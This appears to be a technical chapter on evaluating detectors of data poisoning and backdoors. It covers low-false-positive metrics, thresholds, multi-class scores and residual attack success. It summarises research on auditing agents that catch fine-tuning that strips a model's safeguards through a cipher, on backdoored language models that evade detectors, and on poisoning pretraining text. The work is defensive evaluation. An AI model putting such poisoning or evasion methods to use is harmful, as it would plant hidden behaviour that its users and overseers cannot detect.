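The table shows results from Hu and colleagues on ToxicChat, whose test set has 4,721 harmless prompts and 362 toxic ones. Their own detector, MULI, uses the probabilities that a chatbot assigns to the first word of its reply, because words such as "Sorry" become more likely after a toxic prompt even when the chatbot answers it.

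| Detector | Accuracy at best threshold | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 97.72% | 98.34% | 81.22% | 42.54% |
| LlamaGuard | 95.53% | 90.88% | 49.72% | 5.25% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 94.94% | 86.19% | 38.95% | 6.08% |

MULI's accuracy is only about two percentage points higher than LlamaGuard's, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it catches eight times as many toxic prompts. A detector that flagged no prompts would be 92.9% accurate.

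Some detectors give only a verdict, so an evaluator can't adjust their threshold. When Hu and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to classify the prompts, it had a TPR of 71.8% and an FPR of 1.4%. For a fair comparison, they set MULI's threshold to give the same FPR, and its TPR was 86.7%. The same approach works for a poisoning detector with a fixed threshold.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) applies the measure to malicious training data. Companies that sell access to language models often let customers fine-tune them, or train them further on their own data. A malicious customer can use this to remove a model's safeguards. In one attack, the data teaches the model a cipher, and the model then answers harmful questions only when the customer encodes them. Each training example looks harmless, so a filter that checks examples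 one at a time misses the attack.

Egler and colleagues use an auditing agent, a language model that can use tools, to do the checking. The agent can read the training data, question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and run a set of harmful test questions. It can adapt the questions to a suspected attack, for example by encoding them in the cipher. It then assigns a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested several sets of tools on eight malicious fine-tuned models and five benign ones, auditing each model 20 times with each set.

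| Tools | AUROC | TPR at 0% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 0.849 | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, model queries and adapted test questions | 0.865 | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data | 0.811 | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus summaries and Python | 0.811 | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The last two sets of tools have the same AUROC, but their TPRs at an FPR of 1% are 4.2% and 56.2%. The agent that only reads the training data has a higher AUROC than either, so someone choosing by AUROC would prefer it.

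The low-FPR figures, however, depend on a few benign audits. With 100 benign audits, an FPR of 1% is a single false positive. The agent with every tool reaches it by flagging scores of 9 or more, and allowing no false positives lowers its TPR from 56.2% to 6.2%. The 4.2% may not correspond to any real threshold, since it would equal 6.7 of the 160 malicious audits. Egler and colleagues probably interpolated between two thresholds. At an FPR of 5%, the two sets of tools perform almost equally, so a few benign audits could account for most of the difference at 1%. The table is therefore weak evidence that adding Python made the agent much better.

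Some of the false positives are also debatable. One benign model, fine-tuned on a language with little available text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful questions, so its high risk score was partly justified.

Combining repeated audits greatly improved detection at low FPRs. A second agent read the results of ten separate audits, could investigate further, and gave the final score. When the only tools were the training data and model queries, this raised the TPR at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%, while AUROC rose only from 0.788 to 0.843.

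Even an FPR of 1% may be too high for screening fine-tuning jobs. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, only about 5% of the jobs that the agent flags when given every tool would be malicious. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent needs a higher TPR and a lower FPR before companies can rely on it.

### Setting a threshold without labelled poison

To find the TPR at an FPR of 1%, an evaluator chooses the threshold using the test set's labels, which a defender doesn't have. Arp and colleagues include tuning a threshold on test data among their ten common mistakes, because the same threshold can perform very differently on real data. They recommend choosing it on a separate validation set. The evaluator can then report the TPR and FPR that this threshold gives on the test set, even if the FPR differs from 1%.

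A defender with some trusted clean items can set a threshold without any known poison, as *RPP* does with its 100 clean images. The rule is to rank the scores of the n trusted images from lowest to highest and use the score at position α(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the target FPR. With α = 5% and n = 100, the position is 5.05, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest score.

The proof of the resulting limit is short. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution as the trusted ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among and around their 100 scores. It falls at or below the sixth-lowest with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. In general,

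FPR ≤ α + 1/(n + 1),

because rounding up adds at most one position out of n + 1. For α = 5% and n = 100, the limit is 6.0%.

This limit applies to the average FPR over many possible sets of trusted images. *RPP* states it as if it held for each set, but the probability distribution in its proof shows that the FPR varies from set to set. About one set in 20 gives a true FPR above 10% with 100 trusted images, or above about 6.3% with 1,000.

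The measured FPRs are often much higher than either limit. With α = 5% and 100 trusted images, *RPP* reports FPRs of up to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet, both averaged over several runs. An unlucky choice of trusted images can't plausibly explain rates that high.

*RPP* doesn't explain the excess, though it warns that unrepresentative trusted images can affect false positives. When the trusted images had the same class imbalance as the training data, the FPR against the BadNets attack ranged from 0.5% to 13.7%. A mismatch in class sizes may explain part of the excess. But with matching class imbalance, the FPR reached 23.0% against another attack, and it was 19.6% in one test on balanced data.

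Another likely cause is that the detector's preliminary network has trained on the suspect images but not on the trusted ones. Networks are usually more confident about images they have trained on, so noise should change those predictions less. Clean suspect images would then have lower scores than trusted images, and the proof would no longer apply.

One test in the appendix fits this explanation. *RPP* set aside 1,000 clean images and used some to choose the threshold and the rest to measure the FPR. With α = 5% and 100 images for the threshold, the FPR was between 4.0% and 5.5%. *RPP* describes these figures as 95th percentiles over 300 repetitions, but that percentile should be about 10%, so they are more likely averages. No experiment tests the explanation directly. A defender could try adding the trusted images to the preliminary network's training, so that its training data includes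 both groups.

An FPR of 5% is also too high for many uses when poison is rare, and a small trusted set limits how far the defender can lower it. The strictest threshold this method allows is the lowest trusted score. With 100 trusted images, a new clean image has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below it. For an average FPR of 0.1%, the defender needs 999 trusted images. *RPP* describes about 1,000 matching clean images as hard to obtain in practice, and reports almost the same TPR at α = 5% with 100 as with 1,000.

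### How many items a test needs

The 3/n rule of thumb for a test with no false positives comes from a short calculation. If a detector's true FPR is p, the chance that it flags none of n independent clean items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate (FPR) is below 0.1%, a detector has to classify about 3,000 clean items without a false positive. If its FPR were 0.1% or higher, a test of that size would produce no false positives less than 5% of the time. If the detector flags some of the clean items, the test needs to be larger.

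| False positives in the test | Clean items needed to show an FPR below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The same formula works for misses. To show that a detector misses less than 5% of the poison, a test needs about 60 poisoned items, and the detector has to catch all of them.

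Tests of federated learning are usually much smaller than this. Suppose a detector makes no errors on 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, the numbers used in most tests of FLForensics. Its true FPR could still be as high as 3.7% and its FNR as high as 14%.

Hu and colleagues also report TPRs at an FPR of 0.01%, but their test sets are too small to measure an FPR that low. On ToxicChat, 0.01% of the 4,721 harmless prompts is less than half a prompt, so the threshold has to be above every harmless prompt's score. A new harmless prompt would have about a 0.02% chance of scoring higher than all 4,721, which is twice the stated FPR. The true FPR at that threshold could be as high as 0.06%. The reported TPR, which was 24% for MULI, also depends on a single unusual prompt, the highest-scoring harmless one.

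These limits assume that the items are independent. For the auditing agent with every tool, one false positive in 100 benign audits would give an upper limit of 4.7% on the FPR. But the audits covered only five benign models, and repeated audits of one model are likely to agree. If each model counts as one item, the upper limit would be 45% even with no false positives. Testing more benign models would reduce this uncertainty much more than auditing the same five again.

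Clients in the same training run aren't independent either, so an evaluator can repeat the run with new data splits and random seeds and count each run as one observation. If 60 runs produce no false positives, the long-run share of runs with at least one is probably below 5%.

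## Scoring a classifier that names the type of attack

Some detectors also name the type of attack for each item they flag. The evaluator then has to combine the results for several classes into one score, and most of the usual scores can stay high even if the classifier never finds one of the types.

A hypothetical test set has 10,000 training examples, each with exactly one true type. Of these, 9,400 are clean, 400 have flipped labels, 150 carry a backdoor trigger and a false label, and 50 are clean-label poisons without a trigger.

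| True type | Labelled clean | Labelled flip | Labelled backdoor | Labelled clean-label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,350 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 9,400 |
| Flip | 30 | 370 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Backdoor | 90 | 15 | 45 | 0 | 150 |
| Clean-label | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 9,520 | 425 | 55 | 0 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels 9,765 examples correctly, so its accuracy is 97.7%, compared with 94.0% for a classifier that labels every example clean. But it labels 90 of the 150 backdoored examples and all 50 clean-label poisons as clean.

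### Macro, micro and weighted averages

Each class has its own recall, precision and F1, calculated by treating that class as positive and the other three as negative.

| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.5% | 98.2% | 0.99 |
| Flip | 92.5% | 87.1% | 0.90 |
| Backdoor | 30.0% | 81.8% | 0.44 |
| Clean-label | 0% | undefined | 0 |

Macro-averaging gives every class the same weight. Macro-averaged recall, the multi-class form of balanced accuracy, is 55.5%, and macro-F1 is 0.58. Weighted averaging weights each class by its number of examples, which gives an F1 of 0.97. Micro-averaging adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and calculates one F1 from the totals.

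Micro-F1 equals accuracy here. Every wrong label is a false positive for the class that the classifier chose and a false negative for the true class, so both totals equal the number of errors. With C correct labels and E errors,

micro-F1 = 2C / (2C + E + E) = C / (C + E) = accuracy.

Accuracy and micro-F1 are equal when the totals include every class, so a paper that reports both gives the same number twice. They differ if the evaluator leaves out the clean class. Micro-F1 over the three attack types is 0.77, with a precision of 86.5% and a recall of 69.2%.

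Weighted F1 has the same fault as accuracy, because the clean class gets 94% of the weight and the clean-label poisons get 0.5%. A classifier that flags nothing has a weighted F1 of 0.91.

Arp and colleagues warn that macro-averaging is known to overestimate small classes and micro-averaging to underestimate them. In the example, one clean-label poison counts as much as 188 clean examples in macro-averaged recall and as much as one clean example in accuracy, but neither weight is based on the harm an error does.

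Precision for the clean-label type is zero divided by zero, and so undefined, because the classifier never uses that label. Macro-precision is 67% if the evaluator sets the undefined value to zero, 89% if the class is left out, and 92% if the value is set to one. F1 calculated from the counts is zero rather than undefined, because the 50 misses keep its denominator above zero. Some evaluators still drop the class from macro-F1, which would raise the score from 0.58 to 0.77 by ignoring the classifier's worst failure. Evaluators should leave out a class only if the test set has no examples of it, and they should state the convention they use.

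### Multi-class MCC

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also has a version for several classes. Let s be the number of examples and c the number labelled correctly. For each class k, let t be the number of examples that belong to it and p the number that the classifier assigns to it. Then

MCC = (c · s − Σ t·p) / √[(s² − Σ t²)(s² − Σ p²)],

where each sum runs over the classes. The numerator compares the correct labels with the number expected by chance. If the classifier handed out the same labels at random, it would get Σ t·p / s right, which is about 8,967 here, against the actual 9,765. The MCC is 0.78.

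The four-class classifier can miss one attack type completely and still have a high MCC if it does well on the larger classes, whereas a two-class detector that never finds the positive class cannot have an MCC above zero. The next table shows how little some scores would change if the classifier found all 50 clean-label poisons and its other labels stayed the same.

| Score | Flag nothing | Finds no clean-label poison | Finds all 50 |
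|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and micro-F1 | 94.0% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | 25.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| Lowest recall of any attack type | 0% | 0% | 30.0% |

The macro-averages respond strongly to the change, but they don't show which attack type the classifier misses. A balanced accuracy of 55.5% could also come from a recall of about 55% on every class, and only the separate recalls distinguish the two cases.

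### Calling an attack clean or giving it the wrong name

All the scores above count a backdoored example labelled "flip" as an error. If the defender deletes everything the classifier flags, this error is harmless, because the example would be deleted with either label. Labelling the same example "clean" leaves it in the training data.

An evaluator can separate missed attacks from misnamed ones by computing two scores for each attack type. The first is the share of examples of that type that the classifier flags under any attack label. The second is the share of those flagged examples that it names correctly.

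| True type | Flagged as any attack | Named correctly, of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 370 of 400 (92.5%) | 370 of 370 (100%) |
| Backdoor | 60 of 150 (40%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Clean-label | 0 of 50 (0%) | none to name |
| All attacks | 430 of 600 (71.7%) | 415 of 430 (96.5%) |

Multiplying the two shares gives an overall naming recall of 69.2%. The classifier is good at naming the attacks it detects but weaker at detecting them. Better naming could add at most 15 correct labels, while better detection could add up to 170.

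Misidentifying the type of attack matters when the response depends on the type. The server in a federated network might ask a client with flipped labels to correct its data, since the flips could be honest mistakes, but expel a client that plants backdoor triggers. If the server misclassifies a backdoor attack as label flipping, the attacker stays in the network.

The expected cost used for two-class detectors also works here if each kind of error has its own weight. Suppose the weight is 20 for a poisoned example passed as clean, 1 for a clean example flagged and 2 for a wrongly named attack. The 170 misses then add 3,400 to the total, the 50 false alarms add 50 and the 15 wrongly named attacks add 30. Misses make up 98% of the total, although they are only 72% of the errors.

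Missing one type of attack can also do more harm than missing another. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares label flipping and backdoors on small image datasets. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the handwritten digits, random label flips lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression model from 90.1% to 83.0%, a drop that a defender might notice in ordinary tests. The same amount of backdoor poison left accuracy at 89.8%, but the attack worked on 98.8% of the triggered images. A defender who misses the backdoor is therefore less likely to find it later than one who misses the label flips.

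This difference between the two types of attack isn't fixed. Label flipping lowered the accuracy of a random forest, another kind of model, by at most 0.75 percentage points on the digits. Dahme's flips, which all relabeled trucks as cars, left overall accuracy unchanged.

### Published attack-type classifiers

*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that finds malicious clients in federated learning and then names their attacks. The server extracts four features from each client's update: the signs of its values, their rank among the clients' values, the part for the final classification layer, and the part for the earlier layers. An anomaly in one of these features indicates what the attacker altered.

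FLTracer correctly named 95% of dirty-label attacks, 80% of backdoors, and 84.4% of sign-flipping attacks, in which a client reverses the signs of its update. It correctly named 78% of adaptive untargeted attacks, whose updates damage the model while imitating honest ones. These percentages don't show whether FLTracer mistook the remaining backdoors for one other attack or for several.

The naming rates probably also leave out undetected attacks, since FLTracer names an attack only after detecting the client. The table combines the published naming rates with the average true positive rate (TPR) for each type, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results for individual attacks. The last column assumes that the naming rates cover only detected clients and would hold in all the detection tests.

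| Attack | Detected | Named correctly | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping | 91.0% | 84.4% | 77% |
| Adaptive untargeted | 97.0% | 78.0% | 76% |
| Dirty label | 80.7% | 95.0% | 77% |
| Backdoor | 99.1% | 80.0% | 79% |

The naming rates differ by 17 points, but the combined rates differ by only about four. FLTracer has its highest naming rate but its lowest detection rate on dirty-label attacks, so someone who read only the naming rates would think it handled those attacks best.

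Papers also differ in what they mean by "dirty label" and "label flipping". Zhang and colleagues use "dirty label" for relabelling examples of one class as another, which is label flipping. Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use it for adding irrelevant images under false labels, such as pictures of buses labelled as digits. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) uses "label flipping" for adding a trigger to a text and changing its label, which most other papers call a backdoor.

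Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST, the US standards institute, lists model poisoning under three identifiers, depending on the system and the attacker's aim. Official lists therefore don't settle what counts as one type of attack. A reader has to check that two classifiers' labels mean the same thing before comparing their scores.

Ovi and Gangopadhyay claim their method can distinguish label flipping from dirty labelling. Each client sends the server a compressed record of how its network responds to each training example. The server groups these records by class and compares the positions of the groups across clients. In a test on handwritten digits, a client that had swapped the labels 0 and 1 also had the positions of those two groups swapped. For a client trained on vehicle pictures labelled as digits, every group was out of place.

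The evidence for naming attack types in that test is a plot of two honest clients and one of each malicious kind. A later test on sounds added another client with flipped labels, whose groups had also visibly swapped. With one correct answer for dirty labelling, the true recall could be as low as 5% at the usual confidence level. The "above 85% accuracy" in the abstract is for a separate step that finds mislabelled examples, not for naming attacks.

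A full confusion matrix for types of poisoning is hard to find. The nearest published example is in *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), which gives a separate two-class table for each of several attacks. The detector doesn't name the attack, but the tables show how much its performance depends on the type. Two of them, for attacks called image poisoning and lazy poisoning, contain these counts:

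| | Image poisoning: flagged | Passed | Lazy poisoning: flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (32) | 16 | 16 | 6 | 26 |
| Clean (128) | 3 | 125 | 3 | 125 |

Recall is 50% for image poisoning and 19% for lazy poisoning, while accuracy is 88% and 82%. Flagging nothing would score 80%.

A third table covers lazy poisoning when the system also blacklists clients. The detector still catches six poisoned items and raises three false alarms, but the 26 misses are no longer in the table, so recall rises to 100% and accuracy to 98%. The detector did not get better at recognising lazy poisoning, though the defence as a whole improved if blacklisting kept those 26 items from reaching the server.

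The true labels can be wrong too. The same paper notes that when it reports changing 600 labels at random, the real number is probably around 530, because some labels were "changed" to their existing values and some examples were drawn twice. If an evaluator records the unchanged examples as flipped, a classifier that correctly calls them clean is scored as wrong.

Studies of network intrusions have more attack data, but they don't always separate the types of attack either. Thiyagarajan and Williams merged three kinds of web attack into a single "malicious" label, which they list as a limitation of their study.

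### Why the lowest recall is safer than the average

A test set's mix of attacks is the evaluator's choice, while the attacks on a real system are the attacker's. If a share w of the poisoned examples belongs to each type, then

overall TPR = Σ w · (TPR of that type).

In the four-class example, the classifier flags 92.5% of flips, 40% of backdoors and no clean-label poisons, which gives an overall TPR of 71.7%. If the numbers of flips and clean-label poisons were swapped, to 50 and 400, the same classifier's overall TPR would fall to 17.7% and its accuracy to 94.4%, barely above the baseline. If an attacker used only clean-label poisons, the TPR would be zero.

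A weighted average of the TPRs for each attack type can't be lower than the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when every attack is of that type. The lowest TPR is therefore the only one of these figures that the detector achieves, at least, against every mix of the tested attacks. An average is the right figure if the mix is known and nobody adjusts it to the detector, as with accidental labelling errors. Arp and colleagues recommend that security evaluations usually assume an adaptive adversary, who looks for weaknesses in the particular system.

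Even an unweighted average depends on how finely the evaluator divides the attacks. FLTracer's abstract reports an average TPR of over 96.88%, which matches the mean of 57 combinations of attack, dataset and model. Of these, 24 use backdoors, 18 use six versions of one adaptive attack, and only three use dirty-label attacks. If backdoors and each of the five untargeted attack types had equal weight, the average would be 93.8%. Dirty-label attacks have the lowest average of any type, at 80.7%, and the lowest result for a single combination is 67.5%.

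Ranking detectors by their lowest score instead of their average can change which one looks best. In Thiyagarajan and Williams's ranking by average MCC, the top classifier's lowest score was 87.3 out of 100 and the second's was 90.9, so the second did better in its worst case.

The lowest recall must be reported with the false positive rate (FPR), because a detector that flags everything has 100% recall on every attack type. In the test where FLTracer caught 67.5% of the malicious clients, an existing defence called DnC caught 70.3%. But DnC also flagged 32.6% of the honest clients, compared with 7.8% for FLTracer.

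The lowest recall across attack types can also mislead when the test has few examples of each type. Finding none of 50 clean-label poisons is strong evidence of failure, since the true recall is unlikely to be above 6%. A moderately low minimum is weaker evidence, because with many types, one will probably score poorly by chance. For example, if a detector's true recall is 90% on each of ten types and the test has 20 examples of each, there is about a 76% chance that at least one measured recall will be 80% or lower. The evaluator can retest the lowest-scoring type on new examples to see whether the weakness is real.

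### When the worst type may not matter

The main objection to using the lowest recall is that it may come from an attack nobody would bother with. If the attack is very hard to carry out or does nothing to the model, missing it does the defender little harm, and choosing a detector for its recall on that attack could mean accepting worse protection against more serious ones.

Zhang and colleagues make this argument for dirty-label attacks. In one setting FLTracer caught only 75% of the malicious clients, but the model's accuracy fell by just 2.2%, which they attribute to the weakness of the attack. But under the same kind of attack, accuracy fell by as much as 10.9% when DnC was the defence. DnC caught fewer malicious clients, so the attack may have caused the larger drop. DnC also flagged 45% of the honest clients in the corresponding detection test, so losing their training data could explain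 the drop instead.

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) supports the objection more directly. The attackers flipped labels to try to make a shared image model classify circles as donuts, but the attack was ineffective unless they relabelled most of the circle images. When a tenth of the clients were malicious, those clients held only 31 of the 1,381 circle images. Dahme's label-flipping attack succeeded with about a quarter of the truck clips relabelled, so the share needed varies a lot between systems.

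Clean-label attacks can also need more poison. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* notes that a text backdoor typically requires a much higher poisoning rate if the labels stay correct. Whether this protects the defender depends on how much of the attacker's other poison the detector catches. To get 100 poisoned examples past a detector that catches 40% of them, an attacker has to plant about 167. Switching to an attack type that the detector never catches saves poison only if the new attack needs fewer than 1.7 times as many examples. If the detector catches 92.5% of the first type, as it does with flips in the four-class example, switching saves poison even if the new attack needs up to about 13 times as many.

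An evaluator can therefore leave an attack type out of the minimum recall, but only after showing that the attack fails on the system in question with as much poison as an attacker could realistically place. The evaluator should still report that type's recall. Averaging recall across types doesn't address the objection, because an average also gives weight to harmless attacks.

### Detection can vary within one attack type

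Some attacks can be much harder to catch than others of the same type. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that label flipping is much harder to counter when the attacker relabels one class as another, such as cats as dogs, than when the new labels are random. An evaluator who tests only random flips could report a high recall for "label flipping" that doesn't hold for the targeted kind.

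The way an attacker trains a backdoored model can matter as much as the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors that examine a finished language model. PICCOLO and DBS search for text that makes the model misclassify clean inputs, then judge whether the model has a backdoor by how well that text works. The third, Meta Classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

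On a standard benchmark of 140 models, half of them backdoored, the detectors caught 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored models. They labelled 96%, 83% and 100% of the clean ones as clean.

Yan and colleagues then made their own backdoored models, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They trained each in three ways.

| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stops |
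|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack succeeds 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack succeeds 70% of the time |

Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, aggressive and conservative training both made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. On a hate speech dataset, changing the training reduced the share of backdoored models that Meta Classifier caught from 100% to zero.

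Yan and colleagues examined one case closely to explain the failures. After conservative training, the model had learned the backdoor less thoroughly. Its loss on the true trigger, a measure of how poorly the trigger produces the attacker's answer, was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search might therefore reach the trigger without identifying it as one. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, so near matches gave the search no signal that it was close. Aggressive training also moved the model's weights far from those of the example models used to train Meta Classifier.

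Those examples came from the benchmark's range of settings, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and 1% to 10% of the data poisoned. Both unusual kinds of training fall outside this range. Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at different intensities among the examples, but they didn't test whether this helps.

PICCOLO's detection rate also depended on the dataset. It detected 81% of the backdoored models in the benchmark but almost none of the moderately trained ones on one of the two datasets.

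Yan and colleagues call their main score "detection accuracy", but they calculate it only on backdoored models, so it is recall. It doesn't measure how many clean models the detectors would flag in the same tests, and a detector that flagged every model would score 100%. They also tested only one victim model, so the size of the effect could differ for larger language models.

Not every attacker can choose all of these settings. An attacker who trains and publishes a model controls the learning rate and the length of training as well as the poison, while one who adds poison to another developer's dataset controls only the poison, including how much of it to use. An evaluator should vary whatever the expected attacker controls and report the lowest recall for each attack type. The detector's true worst-case recall may be lower, because the attacker may find a variant that the evaluator didn't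 test.

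## Measuring the harm that remains after detection

A detector's error rates measure how often it mislabels items, but the defender wants to know whether a model trained on the remaining data is safe. Some attacks still work after a detector has removed most of the poison. Other attacks fail even if none of the poison is removed, so failing to detect them does not harm the model.

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) explain in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* that missed poison leaves the attack success rate (ASR) high, while false alarms lower clean accuracy because the model has less data to learn from. The outcome also depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Chen, Wu and Zhou use them to make the model unlearn the backdoor instead of deleting them. When the model predicts a flagged image's given label, they adjust it away from that prediction.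 Wrongly flagging a clean image could then do more damage than deleting it, because the model unlearns a correct answer.

Error rates alone don't predict the size of these effects, so the evaluator has to measure them. The basic procedure is to run the detector, remove what it flags, train a new model on the rest and measure that model's ASR and clean accuracy. To interpret the two figures, the evaluator needs a few more training runs with the same settings:

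| Training data | Purpose of the run |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the poison | Check that the attack works |
| What remains after filtering | Measure the remaining harm |
| Everything except the poison | Find the ASR and clean accuracy that perfect detection would give |
| Everything except a random selection, as large as the set of flagged items | Check whether the attack fails without any detection |

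The third run is necessary because a model trained without poison can also give the attacker's answer by mistake.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against the edge attack on CIFAR-10, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 17.4%. FLForensics found 18 of the 20 malicious clients and flagged no honest ones. When the server trained a new model without the flagged clients, the ASR fell to 5.6% and clean accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. Measuring how much of the 5.6% comes from the two missed clients would require a run without any malicious clients.

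Jia and colleagues say they chose this case because it had the highest false negative rate, but the test on fruit photographs had a slightly higher one, at one missed client out of eight. The attack they chose was also fairly weak to begin with, so the result doesn't show how well retraining works when FLForensics misses clients in a strong attack.

### How much poison is left

Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned documents into a language model's training text, and about 250 are enough for the attack to work. A detector with 70% recall leaves 300 poisoned documents in the text, so the attack works. A detector with 80% recall leaves 200, which may be too few. In a corpus of ten million documents, catching the extra 100 would raise detection accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points.

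To leave fewer poisoned items than the attack needs, a detector must have

recall > 1 − (number the attack needs) / (number planted).

| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 95% |
| 25,000 | 99% |

No fixed recall below 100% is therefore enough against an attacker who can keep adding poison.

The threshold of 250 comes from the gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues tested, and other attacks and models may need more or fewer documents. Even for that attack, the true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250, so the 200 documents the better detector misses might still be enough. The formula also weights all poisoned documents equally, but the ones a detector misses could be weaker or stronger than average.

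The image experiments in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* show that a detector can have fairly high recall and still do little to stop an attack. The study trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing. Its backdoor attack put a small white square in the corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the images and relabelled them as one chosen class. Even at 5%, or 400 images, the ASR was between 96.7% and 100%.

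If an attacker poisoned 20% of the images, a detector with a recall of 75% would remove 1,200 and leave 400. Since 400 were enough in the 5% test, the backdoor would probably still work almost every time. The study didn't test smaller amounts, so it doesn't show how many poisoned images a detector could safely miss.

### Misses that do no harm

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt their methods to evade FLForensics. The table shows some of these tests, each with 20 malicious and 80 honest clients. The client counts are calculated from the published rates. The ASR is for the poisoned model, before the server removes any clients.

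| Change to the attack | ASR | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger of 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |
| Black trigger | 0% | 20 | 10 |
| Trigger of 3 × 3 pixels | 14.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger in random places | 10.2% | 6 | 0 |
| Attack in each round with 20% probability | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |
| Attack in each round with 50% probability | 54.5% | 2 | 1 |

The attacks in the first two tests had almost no effect, so the detector's misses did not harm the models, but an evaluator who looked only at recall would count these tests as its worst failures. The missed clients could still do harm later if they stayed in the network and switched to a trigger that worked.

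Jia and colleagues conclude that FLForensics finds the malicious clients accurately once an attack is effective. The last two rows don't fully support this. In the test with an ASR of 20%, which could be serious in many applications, FLForensics missed 7 of the 20 attackers. If the server removed the flagged clients, 7 of the remaining 86 (about 8%) would be malicious. The ASR should fall with fewer attackers left, but measuring the drop would require retraining.

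### Why clean accuracy does not reveal poisoning

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, but can easily check clean accuracy. High clean accuracy is weak evidence of safety because an ordinary test set contains few or none of the inputs the attacker targets. A backdoor can work every time without changing the model's answer to any image that lacks the trigger. An attack on one image in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points if the other answers stay the same.

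In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, the backdoor had an ASR of at least 96.7% in all 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and amount of poison. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points and rose slightly in three combinations. Random label flips lowered clean accuracy by up to seven points.

However, the attack can't be identified from the size of the drop. When the attacker flipped 20% of the labels on the clothing images, a random forest lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, less than some classifiers lost to the backdoor. Macro-F1 fell by almost the same amounts as accuracy, so it didn't reveal the backdoor either.

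Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, found a similar gap between ordinary test scores and security. They used automated tools to alter Windows malware so that classifiers would mistake it for harmless software. They then simulated adding such files, with the wrong label, to the training data of a new malware classifier.

They varied the amount of altered malware from 0.1% to 20% of the training data, and the share of it labelled harmless from none to all. They trained a classifier for each of the 99 combinations on two datasets. They then measured each classifier's F1 on ordinary files and its evasion rate, the share of new altered malware that it classified as harmless. The evasion rate corresponds to the ASR.

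On the first dataset, a classifier trained without altered malware had an F1 of 0.9960 and an evasion rate of 26.1%. When altered malware labelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%, but F1 was still 0.9960. When it made up 20%, F1 was still 0.9913. The ordinary test files included no altered malware, so F1 could not measure how well the classifier recognised it.

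The effect of the poison is the rise from 26.1%, the rate at which the altered files already evaded the unpoisoned classifier. On the second dataset, the evasion rate was 72.9% before poisoning, so an evaluator who saw only the rate after poisoning would greatly overstate the attack's effect.

The exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The first dataset contains many similar files from a few malware families, and a classifier trained on it had an F1 of only 0.43 on the second. Košťál and Jureček also found after the experiment that one tool had produced faulty files, including duplicates, though they expect this had little effect. They didn't check that the altered files still worked as malware.

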